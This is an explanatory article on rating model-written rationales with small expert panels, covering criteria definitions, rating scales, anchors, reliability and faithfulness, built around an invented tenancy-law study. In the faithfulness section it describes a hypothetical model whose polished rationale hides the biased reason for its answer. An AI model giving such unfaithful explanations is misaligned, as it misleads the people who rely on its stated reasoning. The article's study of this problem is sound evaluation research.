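# Rating model-written rationales with small expert panels: criteria, scales, reliability and reporting

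## What it means to rate a rationale

A rationale is a text in which a language model gives reasons for an answer. The model may write it before the answer, to work towards a conclusion, or afterwards, as a justification. Rationales appeal to researchers because users can read them directly, but *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) also notes that they are hard to evaluate because their form is unconstrained and their claims may not correspond to any measurable evidence in the input.

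Researchers often judge rationales by paying a few people who know the subject to read and score them. Each quality they score, such as relevance, is a criterion. Each rationale they rate is an item, and the raters in a study are its panel. A small panel has about two to five members. In *Self-Filtered Distillation with LLMs-generated Trust Indicators for Reliable Patent Classification* (2025), for example, three annotators with experience of patent examination scored 1,000 rationales from 1 to 5 on logical consistency, task alignment and plausibility. *TLRD* (2026), a paper on teaching models to reason over tables, used five annotators with at least a master's-level background in computer science. They rated rationales for 100 cases from each of four datasets on understandability, structuredness and usefulness for checking a decision. The researchers used only tasks where the model picks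 a category, because raters can then check the rationale against a definite decision.

### Why people, and why so few of them

Raters cannot mark a rationale against an answer key, because many different texts can justify the same answer well. Two lawyers may explain one ruling in a different order and with different examples, and both explanations may be excellent. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020), in *Evaluation of Text Generation*, make the same point about generated text in general, noting that a dialogue system can give several plausible replies to one message and that a document has many acceptable summaries.

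Some tasks can avoid this because annotators can highlight the words in a text that justify a label, and a program can compare their highlights with the words a model picks out. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) observes that explanations in prose have no such reference. Researchers could write one exemplary rationale for each question and count the word sequences that a model's text shares with it, but this penalises valid paraphrases. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to word-overlap measures generally.

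A person has to read the texts, and often that person must understand the subject. Celikyilmaz and colleagues contrast judging fluency, which any competent speaker of the language can do, with judging a generated sentence in which one scientific paper cites another. Raters of such sentences must understand both papers and know the conventions of academic writing, and the researchers who studied that task used fellow researchers as raters instead of crowdworkers. Such people are scarce and their time is expensive. If a lawyer needs five minutes for each rationale, 100 rationales take more than eight hours, and each additional lawyer adds the same amount of time.

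In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 recent papers that used people to evaluate long-form generated text. Among the papers that gave the number of annotators, three was the most common choice (32%), followed by two (20%). The median sample was 170 items, and half of the papers that described their annotators had recruited domain experts.

### An invented study

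Suppose that two language models, A and B, answer questions about tenancy law, such as whether a landlord may keep a deposit because the paint has faded, and give a rationale for each answer. Researchers hire three housing lawyers to help determine which model writes better rationales. Each lawyer scores every rationale from 1 to 5 on comprehension (how easy it is to follow), relevance (how much of it bears on the question) and logical coherence (whether each step follows from the one before).

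The researchers first draw 50 questions at random from a larger collection and take both models' rationales for each, which makes 100 items. Both models get the same questions, so neither gains from an easier set.

They then remove every sign of which model wrote what, because experiments with human and AI text suggest that raters' beliefs about the source can affect their ratings. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, participants who could see the source rated experts' advice as more useful than AI advice, by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale. This advantage disappeared when the source was hidden. Raters may still guess, though, and the clinicians in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* gave better ratings to texts they believed an expert had written, even though they guessed authorship at about chance level. A lawyer may care less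 about which of two models wrote a rationale than about whether a model or a colleague wrote it, but hiding the names takes almost no effort.

The order in which rationales appear can also affect their ratings. One annotator in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that a text seemed more objective when it followed several highly subjective ones. Similarly, a middling rationale may look good after three bad ones. The researchers therefore shuffle the items separately for each lawyer, so that such effects do not favour one model. But because each lawyer then sees the rationales in a different order, some of their disagreement may come from the order alone. The Estonian paper partly explains the differences between its own annotators this way.

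Before rating begins, the lawyers read a written definition of each criterion, score ten practice rationales and discuss where they differed. Mei and colleagues similarly trained the people who coded papers for their survey. Everyone coded ten papers alone, compared the results with those of the lead researchers, discussed the disagreements and then coded five more. The process took three weeks, during which the researchers sharpened some of their definitions. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of four decades of criticism of evaluation in language technology, lists rater calibration and pilot runs among the remedies the field has proposed for unreliable human judgements.

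Each lawyer works alone, reading one question, one answer and one rationale at a time and giving three scores. This is direct rating, and with three lawyers, 100 items and three criteria it yields 900 scores. The researchers could instead have used relative rating, in which each lawyer sees the two models' rationales side by side and picks the better one. Celikyilmaz and colleagues report that comparison produces higher agreement in some cases, but it cannot show whether both texts are poor. It also takes more work as the number of models grows. Two models need 50 comparisons per lawyer, while ten models form 45 pairs and would need 2,250. A preference alone also doesn't show the reason for the choice, which is why *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) breaks the quality of a rationale down into twelve attributes, including repetition, informativeness and grammar.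 Some studies combine the two methods. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), annotators scored explanations on a seven-point scale for qualities such as coverage, then ranked them by overall quality.

The researchers then calculate how much the lawyers agree, usually with a coefficient that allows for chance agreement. Low agreement can mean that the criteria are vague or, as Celikyilmaz and colleagues point out, that the texts do not differ in any way that raters can reliably notice.

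The ratings are then averaged, so a rationale that receives 4, 4 and 2 for coherence gets 3.3. This average hides the lawyer's 2, which may have been careless or may reflect a gap in the argument that only the lawyer spotted.

Finally, the researchers compare the models. Suppose model A averages 3.9 on coherence and model B averages 3.6. For each question, they subtract B's score from A's, which gives 50 differences with a mean of 0.3. If these differences have a standard deviation of 1.0, the standard error of the mean is 1.0/√50, or about 0.14, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.02 to 0.58. Model A is narrowly ahead, but the interval accounts only for uncertainty from sampling the 50 questions, not from choosing the three lawyers.

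### Agreement, reliability, validity and reproducibility

People who write about such scores often use "agreement" and "reliability" interchangeably. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, found this confusion throughout the medical literature they reviewed. Agreement is how closely different raters' scores for the same item match. In one example, experts classified 33 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal, suspicious or pathological. Two of the experts chose the same category for 23 recordings (69.7%). They differed by one category on the other ten, and the same expert always chose the more serious category.

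Reliability is how well scores distinguish items despite error. It depends on how much the items differ, so it can be low even when raters agree closely. Suppose two of the housing lawyers both give 5 for relevance to 90 of the 100 rationales. Of the other ten, each lawyer gives 4 to a different five and 5 to the rest. They agree exactly on 90% of the items, yet the correlation between their scores is about −0.05, because whenever one lawyer marks a rationale down, the other does not. The scores therefore don't help identify the less relevant rationales.

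For coherence, imagine the reverse. A quarter of the rationales get 1 from the first lawyer and 2 from the second, a quarter get 2 and 1, a quarter 4 and 5, and a quarter 5 and 4. The two lawyers never once give the same score, but the correlation is 0.8, since both separate the weak half from the strong half. (Under certain assumptions, the classical theory of testing equates reliability with exactly this correlation.)

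Real panels can fall well short of that. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts scored AI responses about mental health, not rationales, and only about 27% of the variance in their scores reflected real differences between the responses. Such results depend partly on the sample. *Self-Filtered Distillation with LLMs-generated Trust Indicators for Reliable Patent Classification* drew rationales from the low, middle and high bands of an automatic trust score, which probably gave the annotators more to tell apart than a random draw would have. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.641, which the paper described as moderate.

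A score is valid if it measures the quality it is named after. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating systems that people use together with AI, warns that a measure can be reliable without being valid. If all three lawyers unconsciously reward length, their coherence scores may agree closely and separate the items well, but still measure length. No agreement coefficient would reveal the mistake. To find it, the researchers need evidence from outside the ratings, for instance from rationales in which they have planted a logical error.

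*A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2021) found that researchers use "reproducibility" with several incompatible meanings, and recommended a definition from metrology, the science of measurement. Under this definition, reproducibility is a property of a measurement, namely how close repeated results are when the conditions differ in some stated way. If the conditions stay the same, the term is repeatability. In the tenancy study, the panel is the condition most worth changing. Three lawyers from one firm might agree because they share the firm's habits, and three from elsewhere might put model B ahead.

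### Convincing and faithful rationales

Even a valid and reproducible coherence score does not show whether the rationale accurately describes how the model reached its answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that researchers often conflate: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's output.

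Suppose that a pattern in model B's training data makes it tend to decide against any tenant whom the question describes as a student. Its rationale never mentions students. It cites the rule on fair wear and tear and applies it neatly to reach the answer. All three lawyers rightly give the rationale 5 for coherence, even though its argument has nothing to do with why the model answered as it did.

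More legal expertise would not help the lawyers here, because they lack knowledge of the model's inner workings, not of tenancy law. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and hold that people cannot judge faithfulness at all by reading explanations, since anyone who understood the model would not need the explanation. They conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures plausibility and should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. This is hard to dispute for panels that only read and score, yet faithfulness still appears in lists of criteria. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* includes it among its twelve attributes and defines it by asking whether the model's actual computation "or the provided evidence" supports the rationale. A reader can check the evidence but not the computation, so one score would cover two very different things.

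The distinction matters in practice. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because the judge trusts it without good reason.

### How common the method is

Human evaluation is still widespread, though a smaller share of papers now use it. Yang and colleagues used language models to extract information from 14,171 papers at four language-technology conferences, checked samples by hand, and analysed the 3,334 papers that dealt with the main text-generation tasks. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of these papers using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. The share using model judges (language models that score texts in place of or alongside people) rose from under 1% to 46%.

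In the survey, papers with a model judge were 1.28 times as likely as other papers to report human evaluation too, after adjustment for year, task and conference, so model judges do not seem to be simply replacing human raters. The counts from Mei and colleagues suggest that the share of papers with human evaluation fell partly because research on long texts grew faster than the use of human raters. At ACL, one of the field's main annual conferences, 192 of 289 papers on long-form generation (66%) included human evaluation in 2023, compared with 351 of 806 (44%) in 2025. Some of the newer studies also use human ratings as the standard for testing a model judge.

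Several kinds of evidence help readers decide how far to trust these ratings. Work on definitions and scales shows what a score of 4 means, and agreement statistics measure how much raters agree beyond chance. Panel studies, comparisons of rater groups and repeated studies show how closely experts agree in practice and whether other raters would reach the same result. Only experiments that compare ratings with another outcome can show whether highly rated rationales are correct, faithful or useful. Surveys of reporting show how much of this readers can check in a typical paper.

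## How the criteria are defined

A coherence score of 4 means little unless readers know how the raters understood coherence, which they can't tell from the name alone. *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) compares three papers that all report fluency scores. One describes the task only as "judging the question fluency", another defines fluent text as grammatical and well formed, and the third expects it to follow both the grammar and "the correct logic". A grammatical sentence can be clumsy or illogical, so these scores are not comparable.

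A longer version of the same work, *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025), describes an earlier survey of 165 papers on text generation. The papers used more than 200 names for qualities, but these names referred to only 71 distinct criteria. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* also found different names for the same criterion: one paper in its 2021 survey defined "fluent" as grammatical correctness, while another defined "readability" in the same way.

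### What comprehension, relevance and coherence can mean

In the tenancy study, comprehension means how easily a reader can follow the rationale. In *Assessing the Role of Large Language Models Between ChatGPT and DeepSeek* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), respiratory specialists scored chatbots' answers to questions about asthma. There, comprehension meant whether the model had understood the question, rated from 1 to 4. An answer could earn a 4 and still be unreadable to a patient. A 3 meant that the model had understood the question but given incomplete information, even though completeness was a separate criterion on the same form.

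In *Empowering Informal Caregivers of Persons With Early-Stage Dementia by Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had twelve experts score separately whether each answer showed an understanding of the question and whether its language was clear. Here too, the experts rated answers rather than rationales.

A rationale can be relevant to the question or to the answer. A paragraph on deposit-protection schemes may be relevant to a question about a deposit without supporting the answer that the landlord must repay it. Yoo, Zhang and Cao (2025), in *Self-Filtered Distillation with LLM-generated Trust Indicators for Reliable Patent Classification*, had annotators judge relevance to the answer, which the paper calls "task alignment". Annotators scored how well a rationale matched the definition of the patent class the model had chosen. If the class was digital communication, a rationale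 that discussed only antenna structure would get 2 out of 5.

A text can also be relevant to the user's situation. Some of the caregivers' questions in the dementia study included personal details, such as a county of residence or a need for services in Korean. The experts rated a chatbot with added dementia-care material as more relevant than the ordinary version, and one said in an interview that its information was more specific and better suited to the scenario. The form mentioned only "relevant answers", though, so other raters may have interpreted relevance differently. Liu and colleagues had no criterion called relevance. They counted both irrelevant and inaccurate information under "potential bias", so an off-topic paragraph and a false one would lower the same score.

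Researchers may call a rationale logically coherent because its statements do not contradict each other, because its points come in a clear order, or because its conclusions follow from its reasons. A rationale can be orderly and free of contradictions even if its conclusion does not follow from its reasons.

The table below gives suggested wording for each sense. Each definition completes the phrase "a better rationale". This phrasing adapts the standard definitions by Belz and colleagues, which all begin "A better system".

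| Sense | A better rationale... | Question for the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension by the reader | is easier for its intended reader to understand | How easily could a tenant without legal training follow this? |
| Comprehension by the model | contains fewer misreadings of the question | Does the rationale misread any part of the question? |
| Relevance to the question | keeps more closely to the question | How much of the rationale bears on the question? |
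| Relevance to the answer | keeps more closely to the case for its answer | How much of the rationale serves as a reason for the answer? |
| Relevance to the user's situation | takes fuller account of the user's circumstances | How well does the rationale take account of the facts this tenant gave? |
| Coherence as consistency | contains fewer statements that conflict | Do any two statements contradict each other? |
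| Coherence as order | presents its points in a clearer order | How easy is it to see how each point connects with the one before? |
| Coherence as validity | contains fewer conclusions that do not follow | If the stated reasons were true, would every conclusion have to be true? |

The differences matter for a rationale like the following. A tenant of six years asks whether the landlord may keep part of the deposit because the living-room paint has faded. The model answers yes, and gives this rationale:

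> A landlord may deduct the cost of damage that a tenant causes. When a tenant damages a wall, its paint looks worse at the end of the tenancy than at the start. The paint in your living room looks worse than it did at the start. You therefore damaged the wall, and your landlord may deduct the cost of repainting it.

The rationale is easy to follow and shows no misreading of the question. Every sentence bears on the question and is part of the argument for the answer, so a lawyer could reasonably give it a 5 for relevance in both senses. The rationale ignores the six years, which might merit a 2 for relevance to the tenant's situation. No two statements conflict, and the order is clear. But the conclusion does not follow, because sunlight also makes paint look worse. Its first three sentences could all be true even if the tenant never touched the wall, so the rationale deserves a 1 for validity.

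Suppose the form lists "logical coherence" without defining it. One lawyer looks for contradictions and gives 5, another judges the order and gives 5, and the third checks the inference and gives 1. The average is 3.7, which matches none of their ratings. The researchers may conclude that their raters were careless, although each lawyer correctly answered a different question.

### Classifying criteria with QCET

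Clear wording helps within one study, but to compare studies, researchers also need to know whether differently worded criteria measure the same thing. Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020) proposed separating what an evaluation measures from how it measures it. Their classification became a starting point for QCET, the Quality Criteria for Evaluation Taxonomy, which contains 114 standard criteria drawn from 933 evaluation experiments.

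Researchers classify an experiment in QCET by what makes one system better than another in that experiment, and ignore the rest of its design. In one experiment that Belz and colleagues discuss, eight people booked flights through a dialogue system. In another, 200 people carried out searches with two algorithms. In both, a system counted as better if people finished their tasks faster, so both experiments belong under Task Completion Speed.

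QCET classifies criteria in three ways:

- **Frame of reference.** Raters may judge a text on its own, against the input (such as the user's question), against a model answer, or against something outside the system, such as a body of knowledge.
- **Type of quality.** Correctness criteria concern errors that raters can count, so a text with no errors is perfect. Goodness criteria have no such general definition of a perfect text. For a feature, such as complexity, the better end of the scale depends on the purpose.
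- **Aspect.** The criterion may concern the form of a text, its content, or both together.

With the definitions above, the eight senses could be classified as follows.

| Sense | Judged against | Type | Aspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension by the reader | The rationale alone | Goodness | Both |
| Comprehension by the model | The question | Correctness | Content |
| Relevance to the question | The question | Goodness | Content |
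| Relevance to the answer | The answer | Goodness | Content |
| Relevance to the user's situation | The user's circumstances | Goodness | Content |
| Coherence as consistency | The rationale alone | Correctness | Content |
| Coherence as order | The rationale alone | Goodness | Both |
| Coherence as validity | The rationale alone, if it states all its premises | Correctness | Content |

Some of these entries depend on the study. The answer is part of the output if the model writes both the answer and the rationale, but part of the input if researchers supply it and ask the model to justify it. Validity also requires an outside frame of reference when a rationale leaves a legal rule unstated, because the rater must supply the rule to see whether the conclusion follows. This is one case where a panel needs lawyers, because only someone who knows tenancy law can fill in a missing rule, while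 anybody can see that faded paint does not prove damage.

The boundaries between QCET's categories are not always clear. Its code for coherence, QOG-c-3, places it under content, but the accompanying text describes coherence as a property of the whole output, which problems of either form or meaning can reduce. The taxonomy also records only what researchers have measured, and does not establish that raters can measure it well or that it matters for rationales.

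QCET is most useful for working out what an existing study measured. Belz and colleagues recommend collecting the criterion's name, its definition and the question or instructions that raters saw. If these conflict, the question and instructions take priority. This rule does not settle every case. The asthma study described potential bias in terms of irrelevant or inaccurate information, but its scale ran from "highly biased" to "no bias", so the specialists' scores could reflect either that description or the ordinary meaning of bias.

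*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for recording an experiment's design, includes QCET's three distinctions and has room for up to ten criteria. Researchers who complete it before recruiting raters may notice that two of their criteria have the same classification and nearly the same definition.

### An anchored definition from a patent study

Yoo and colleagues gave their annotators a description and an example for every score from 1 to 5 on each criterion. They defined logical consistency as internal consistency without contradictions, and anchored its scores roughly as follows.

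| Score | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Severe contradictions | The invention runs in hardware circuits, but later "purely as software" |
| 2 | Multiple inconsistencies and illogical flow | Key concepts appear disconnected |
| 3 | Minor inconsistencies, acceptable overall | The focus shifts from classification algorithms to preprocessing |
| 4 | Mostly consistent, with small logical leaps | A coherent account ends with a tangential remark |
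| 5 | Completely consistent, with a clear logical flow | A clear account of how a network extracts features and classifies images |

The examples give annotators something concrete to compare a rationale with, but the anchors describe different faults at different points on the scale. The definition and the anchor for 1 concern contradictions, the anchor for 2 adds poor flow, the example for 3 is a change of topic, and the example for 4 is an irrelevant remark. A rationale with one severe contradiction but otherwise perfect flow therefore fits 1, while a muddled one with several smaller inconsistencies fits 2, even though the muddled one may be harder to use.

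No anchor covers a large logical leap. The paint rationale contains no contradictions and flows clearly, so an annotator who followed the definition would give it 5. Another might treat the faulty inference as a logical leap and give it 4. Readers could not tell from either score that the argument fails. Asking separately whether the rationale contains contradictions and whether each conclusion follows would solve the problem.

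The scale may also have been too fine for such short rationales. The prompt limited each one to fewer than 60 words, which leaves little room for multiple inconsistencies. The paper reports one overall agreement figure, not one for each criterion, so readers cannot tell whether annotators disagreed more about logical consistency than about the other two criteria.

Yoo and colleagues defined the third criterion, plausibility, as being technically factual and reasonable within the patent domain, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg use the word for how convincing an explanation is. A confident falsehood could therefore be highly plausible by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition but implausible by Yoo and colleagues' definition.

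### Rubrik: a rubric of yes/no decisions

Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrik's Cube*, replaced scores with a sequence of yes/no decisions. Their rubric, Rubrik, distinguishes three types of explanation, each of which includes the components of the simpler types:

- A **commentary** states a choice (the action) and gives a reason for it. "The landlord may not keep the money, because fading is fair wear and tear" would qualify.
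- A **justification** adds evidence, for instance that the wall faces a sunny window and the tenant lived there for six years.
- An **argument** adds emotional appeals or qualifiers, such as "clearly" or "presumably", that convey the writer's attitude.

The components determine the type, and eight dimensions determine whether an explanation of that type is good or bad.

| Dimension | First applies to | The explanation passes if it... |
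|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | Commentary | has no errors that impede comprehension |
| Word choice | Commentary | has well-formed sentences and language suited to the context |
| Cohesion | Commentary | links its sentences with connectives or shared words |
| Conciseness | Commentary | has no redundant, irrelevant or excess sentences |
| Appropriateness | Commentary | is culturally appropriate and meets expectations for the context |
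| Coherence | Commentary | moves sensibly between ideas and makes sense as a whole |
| Plausibility | Justification | offers evidence consistent with human reasoning and general knowledge |
| Stance clarity | Argument | conveys the writer's attitude clearly |

The researchers chose these dimensions from a longer list in earlier work. They dropped clarity because they found its definitions too vague, and fluency because it overlapped with grammaticality and conciseness. They also excluded fidelity, which concerns a model's inner workings.

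Before rating, evaluators specify the task, the audience and the purpose of the explanations. They then check each explanation for an action and a reason. If either is missing, they assign no type and stop. Otherwise, they check the six dimensions for a commentary. If the explanation fails any of them, it is a bad commentary and the evaluation ends. If it passes all six, it is a good commentary, and it becomes a justification if it also contains evidence. Evaluators then rate the justification as good or bad based on plausibility. Only a good justification goes on to the checks for an argument.

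The team tested Rubrik on CUBE, a dataset of about 26,000 explanations for answers to multiple-choice questions. Seven people and six language models wrote the explanations, which covered commonsense reasoning, logical fallacies, reading comprehension and essay scoring. Two human experts evaluated 920 of them, from 80 questions. Their average agreement was 0.86 on the type of explanation and 0.878 on the individual components and dimensions.

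These high figures come from a custom measure that gives partial credit. If one expert chooses "commentary" and the other "justification", their agreement is scored as 67%, because the types share two of three components. A commentary and an argument score 50%. The researchers chose this design because common coefficients do not account for nested categories, but the results are not comparable with a coefficient that gives no partial credit and corrects for chance.

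The experts' label counts show how much difference this makes. One expert labelled 221 explanations as arguments and the other 422. Given their totals for every type, they could have agreed on the type of at most 714 of the 920 explanations, or 78%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, could not have exceeded about 0.67 for exact matches on type.

An evaluator can agree closely with the experts while giving almost every explanation the same label. Command R+ labelled 894 of the 920 explanations as justifications, yet its agreement with the experts was 0.831 on type and 0.866 on components and dimensions, close to the experts' agreement with each other. Justification is in the middle of the hierarchy, so an evaluator who almost always chooses it is rarely far from anyone else's choice. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues noticed this and designed a second measure that penalises overuse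 of one label. Of the six models, Command R+ scored lowest on it, at 0.346, and GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.476, and became the third evaluator. The paper does not report the two experts' scores on this measure.

Few of the 920 explanations were bad, and most of the bad ones were commentaries. On average, about 97% of the bad commentaries from open models and 99% of those from closed models lacked conciseness. People's bad explanations more often lacked coherence.

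The conciseness result partly reflects the order of the decisions. Evaluators consider plausibility only after an explanation has passed all six earlier dimensions, so an explanation that is both wordy and implausible counts only as wordy. The definition of conciseness is also strict. In one example, an explanation describes how a speaker tries to make Luke eat sheep's brains by making him feel guilty about starving children, and identifies this as an appeal to emotion. This explanation counts as a bad commentary because it repeats details from the question, while a vaguer one that dismisses the speaker's reason as subjective and invalid counts as good. Lawyers might well prefer the first, because a legal rationale usually has to restate the facts it relies on.

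The paint rationale would probably pass under Rubrik. It states a choice, gives a reason, reads well and cites plausible evidence that the paint looks worse than before. A strict evaluator could fail it on coherence, whose definition mentions causal links between sentences. But the rubric's example of incoherence is a text that jumps from someone's relationship to science subjects to whether they like cheese, which gives evaluators little help with an invalid argument that stays on topic. If they pass it, the rationale counts as a good justification. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues acknowledge that Rubrik does not explicitly assess the quality of reasoning.

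### Testing whether the criteria are separate

Three well-defined criteria may still measure the same thing. Correlating their scores can help detect this, but the correlations need to be compared with each criterion's reliability, because noisy scores cannot correlate strongly even when the criteria measure the same thing.

Suppose that any two of the housing lawyers' coherence scores correlate at 0.5, and so do their relevance scores. Under the usual assumptions, 0.5 is then the reliability of one lawyer's scores on each criterion. The researchers correlate one lawyer's coherence scores with another's relevance scores. If both criteria captured exactly the same quality, this correlation would be about 0.5, not 1. To correct for the noise, they divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

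corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of coherence × reliability of relevance)

Here the divisor is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. An observed correlation of 0.2 becomes 0.4, which suggests that the criteria measure two distinct qualities. If the observed correlation is 0.45, the corrected value is 0.9, which suggests that they barely differ. Small studies often have too little data to distinguish these cases. With 100 rationales, a 95% confidence interval around 0.45 runs from about 0.28 to 0.59, or from roughly 0.56 to more than 1 after correction, and this ignores uncertainty in the reliabilities. Averaging over all pairs of lawyers reduces the uncertainty somewhat. With eight criteria, as in the ACORN dataset of rated explanations, there would be 28 pairs of criteria to check.

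Different lawyers should rate the two criteria because of the halo effect, in which one impression influences every score. A lawyer who admires the prose of the paint rationale may give it high marks for coherence without checking the inference. Suppose that each lawyer's coherence and relevance scores correlate at 0.7, while different lawyers' coherence scores correlate at only 0.5. A lawyer's coherence score then predicts the same lawyer's relevance score better than it predicts a colleague's coherence score. This is a strong sign that personal impressions affect both criteria.

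If polished prose sways all three lawyers, their scores on every criterion will rise together, so comparing different lawyers does not remove a halo they share. A high correlation between criteria does not prove that a halo exists either, since a better model may write rationales that are both more relevant and more coherent. To help separate these explanations, the researchers could write two versions of the paint rationale, one with the invalid inference and one with a valid argument of similar length and style, and show them to different lawyers. If the invalid version scores lower only on coherence, the lawyers can distinguish the two criteria. If it also scores lower on relevance, either there is a halo effect or the definitions overlap.

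Some criteria overlap by definition, so even careful rating cannot make them independent. Under Rubrik, an explanation should not pass on coherence unless it has passed on cohesion. In the patent rubric, an irrelevant remark can lower the scores for both logical consistency and task alignment.

Correlations are also uninformative when nearly every text gets full marks. In the asthma study, one model's answers in English all received 4 out of 4 on potential bias, reasoning ability, reliability and safety. Correlations are undefined when scores do not vary, so these scores cannot show whether the specialists treated the four criteria as different qualities.

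Model judges may also have trouble with narrow criteria. Yang and colleagues found that they track human judgements of overall quality but align poorly with people on narrower criteria such as fluency. The wording of a criterion can add to the problem. One definition of adequacy in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) covers both whether the source supports the text and whether the text includes everything the task needs, so a low score could mean that the text invents facts or that it leaves some out.

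Many studies add an overall score. In the 2021 survey of chatbot evaluations, 40 papers used "Overall Quality", although researchers had more than 27 criteria to choose from. An overall score lets raters decide how much each quality matters, so a lawyer can fail the paint rationale for its one fatal step despite high marks elsewhere. But it may add nothing to the other scores. Researchers can check this by predicting one lawyer's overall scores from other lawyers' scores on the separate criteria. If the overall score has a reliability of 0.6, those criteria can explain at most about 60% of its variance. The overall score adds little if they explain 55%, but if they explain only 20%, it may capture a quality missing from the form, or the criterion scores may be noisy.

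An overall score can be hard to interpret, as in the dementia study. According to the abstract, the experts were more satisfied overall with the enhanced chatbot, but the results section gives mean satisfaction scores of 4.58 for the enhanced version and 5.44 for the ordinary one. The enhanced version had slightly higher means on the other eight items. Overall satisfaction therefore followed the other scores if the abstract is right, but if the means are right, the experts disliked something about the enhanced answers that none of those eight items captured.

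## How the rating scale is built

Lawyers who agree on what coherence means still need a scale to record how coherent each rationale is. The scale's format limits what they can report and affects how long they take. The format matters most on a small panel, where one lawyer who uses the scale unusually can supply a third of the scores.

### How many points

A finer scale allows more possible averages, but the extra values may be noise. A lawyer who gives a rationale 71 on a slider today might give it 78 tomorrow.

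| Format | Possible averages from three lawyers | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 4 | Quick, and suits questions with a definite answer | A small slip and a fatal gap both get "no" |
| 3 points | 7 | Leaves room for a partial fault, with few anchors to learn | Most rationales may land in the middle |
| 5 points | 13 | Separates minor faults from serious ones | Lawyers may often differ by a point |
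| 7 points | 19 | Can separate good rationales from excellent ones | Neighbouring anchors are hard to word and to tell apart |
| Slider, 0–100 | 301 | Registers slight differences | Lawyers may use different stretches of the line |

A yes/no scale works well for contradictions, since two statements either conflict or they don't, but less well for broad qualities. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues compared six evaluation methods. Two of the five people who answered yes/no questions wanted options such as "partly true".

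Older experiments found little difference between a slider and a labelled scale. Belz and Kow (2011), in *Discrete vs. Continuous Rating Scales for Language Evaluation in NLP*, had raters judge weather forecasts and image descriptions using a seven-point scale with every point labelled or an unmarked slider. The systems' average scores correlated at about 0.95 between the two formats, and raters strongly preferred the slider. In the main runs, raters agreed with each other slightly more when using the slider to judge the fluency of image descriptions, and more when using the seven-point scale in the other three comparisons.

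When raters in the 2011 experiments used the seven-point scale instead of the slider for the image task, they differed about as much on adequacy and more on fluency. Belz and Kow had earlier suspected, in *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation*, that the slider caused the large differences between raters in this task, but people evidently disagree about how generous to be whether or not they can see numbers.

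The range of the scale may affect reliability slightly. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked twelve graduate students to score 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. The ICC of the twelve-person average was 0.957 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.941 on the 0 to 10 scale and 0.953 on the 0 to 100 scale. By the standard formula for smaller panels, the average of three such raters would reach about 0.85, 0.80 and 0.84. The students could use fractions on every scale, so the experiment does not show whether five whole-number steps are enough.

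A five-point scale is a sensible default for a panel of three lawyers. None of these results gives a strong reason to choose a finer scale, and the lawyers' time is probably better spent on the wording of the anchors.

### Anchors

Labelling only the ends of a scale takes little work, but each lawyer must then decide what 2, 3 and 4 mean. Describing every point settles this in advance, if raters can tell the descriptions apart. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) describes all five points of its quality scale, but a text at the top point is "exceptionally clear" and one at the next point is merely clear. Its two raters came within one point of each other on 82.7% of ratings, but two people choosing scores at random would do so 52% of the time.

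A form might ask "How logically coherent is the rationale?" and offer the scale on the left below. The version on the right covers only whether the conclusions follow from the reasons (validity). Lawyers using it assume that the stated facts and rules are true, ignore style, and choose the lowest score whose description fits.

| Score | Vague scale | Anchored scale |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Very good | Every conclusion follows from the stated reasons |
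| 4 | Good | A conclusion needs an unstated premise, but any housing lawyer would accept it |
| 3 | Acceptable | A side conclusion does not follow, but the answer does not depend on it |
| 2 | Poor | A step towards the answer does not follow, but another stated reason still supports the answer |
| 1 | Very poor | A step towards the answer does not follow, and no other stated reason supports the answer |

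A tenant asks whether the landlord may deduct the cost of cleaning the oven. The model says yes, and gives this rationale:

> Your agreement requires you to return the oven as clean as you found it. The inventory records a clean oven, and the photographs from your last day show thick grease. You therefore broke the agreement, and a landlord may deduct the reasonable cost of putting a breach right. You must have neglected the rest of the flat as well.

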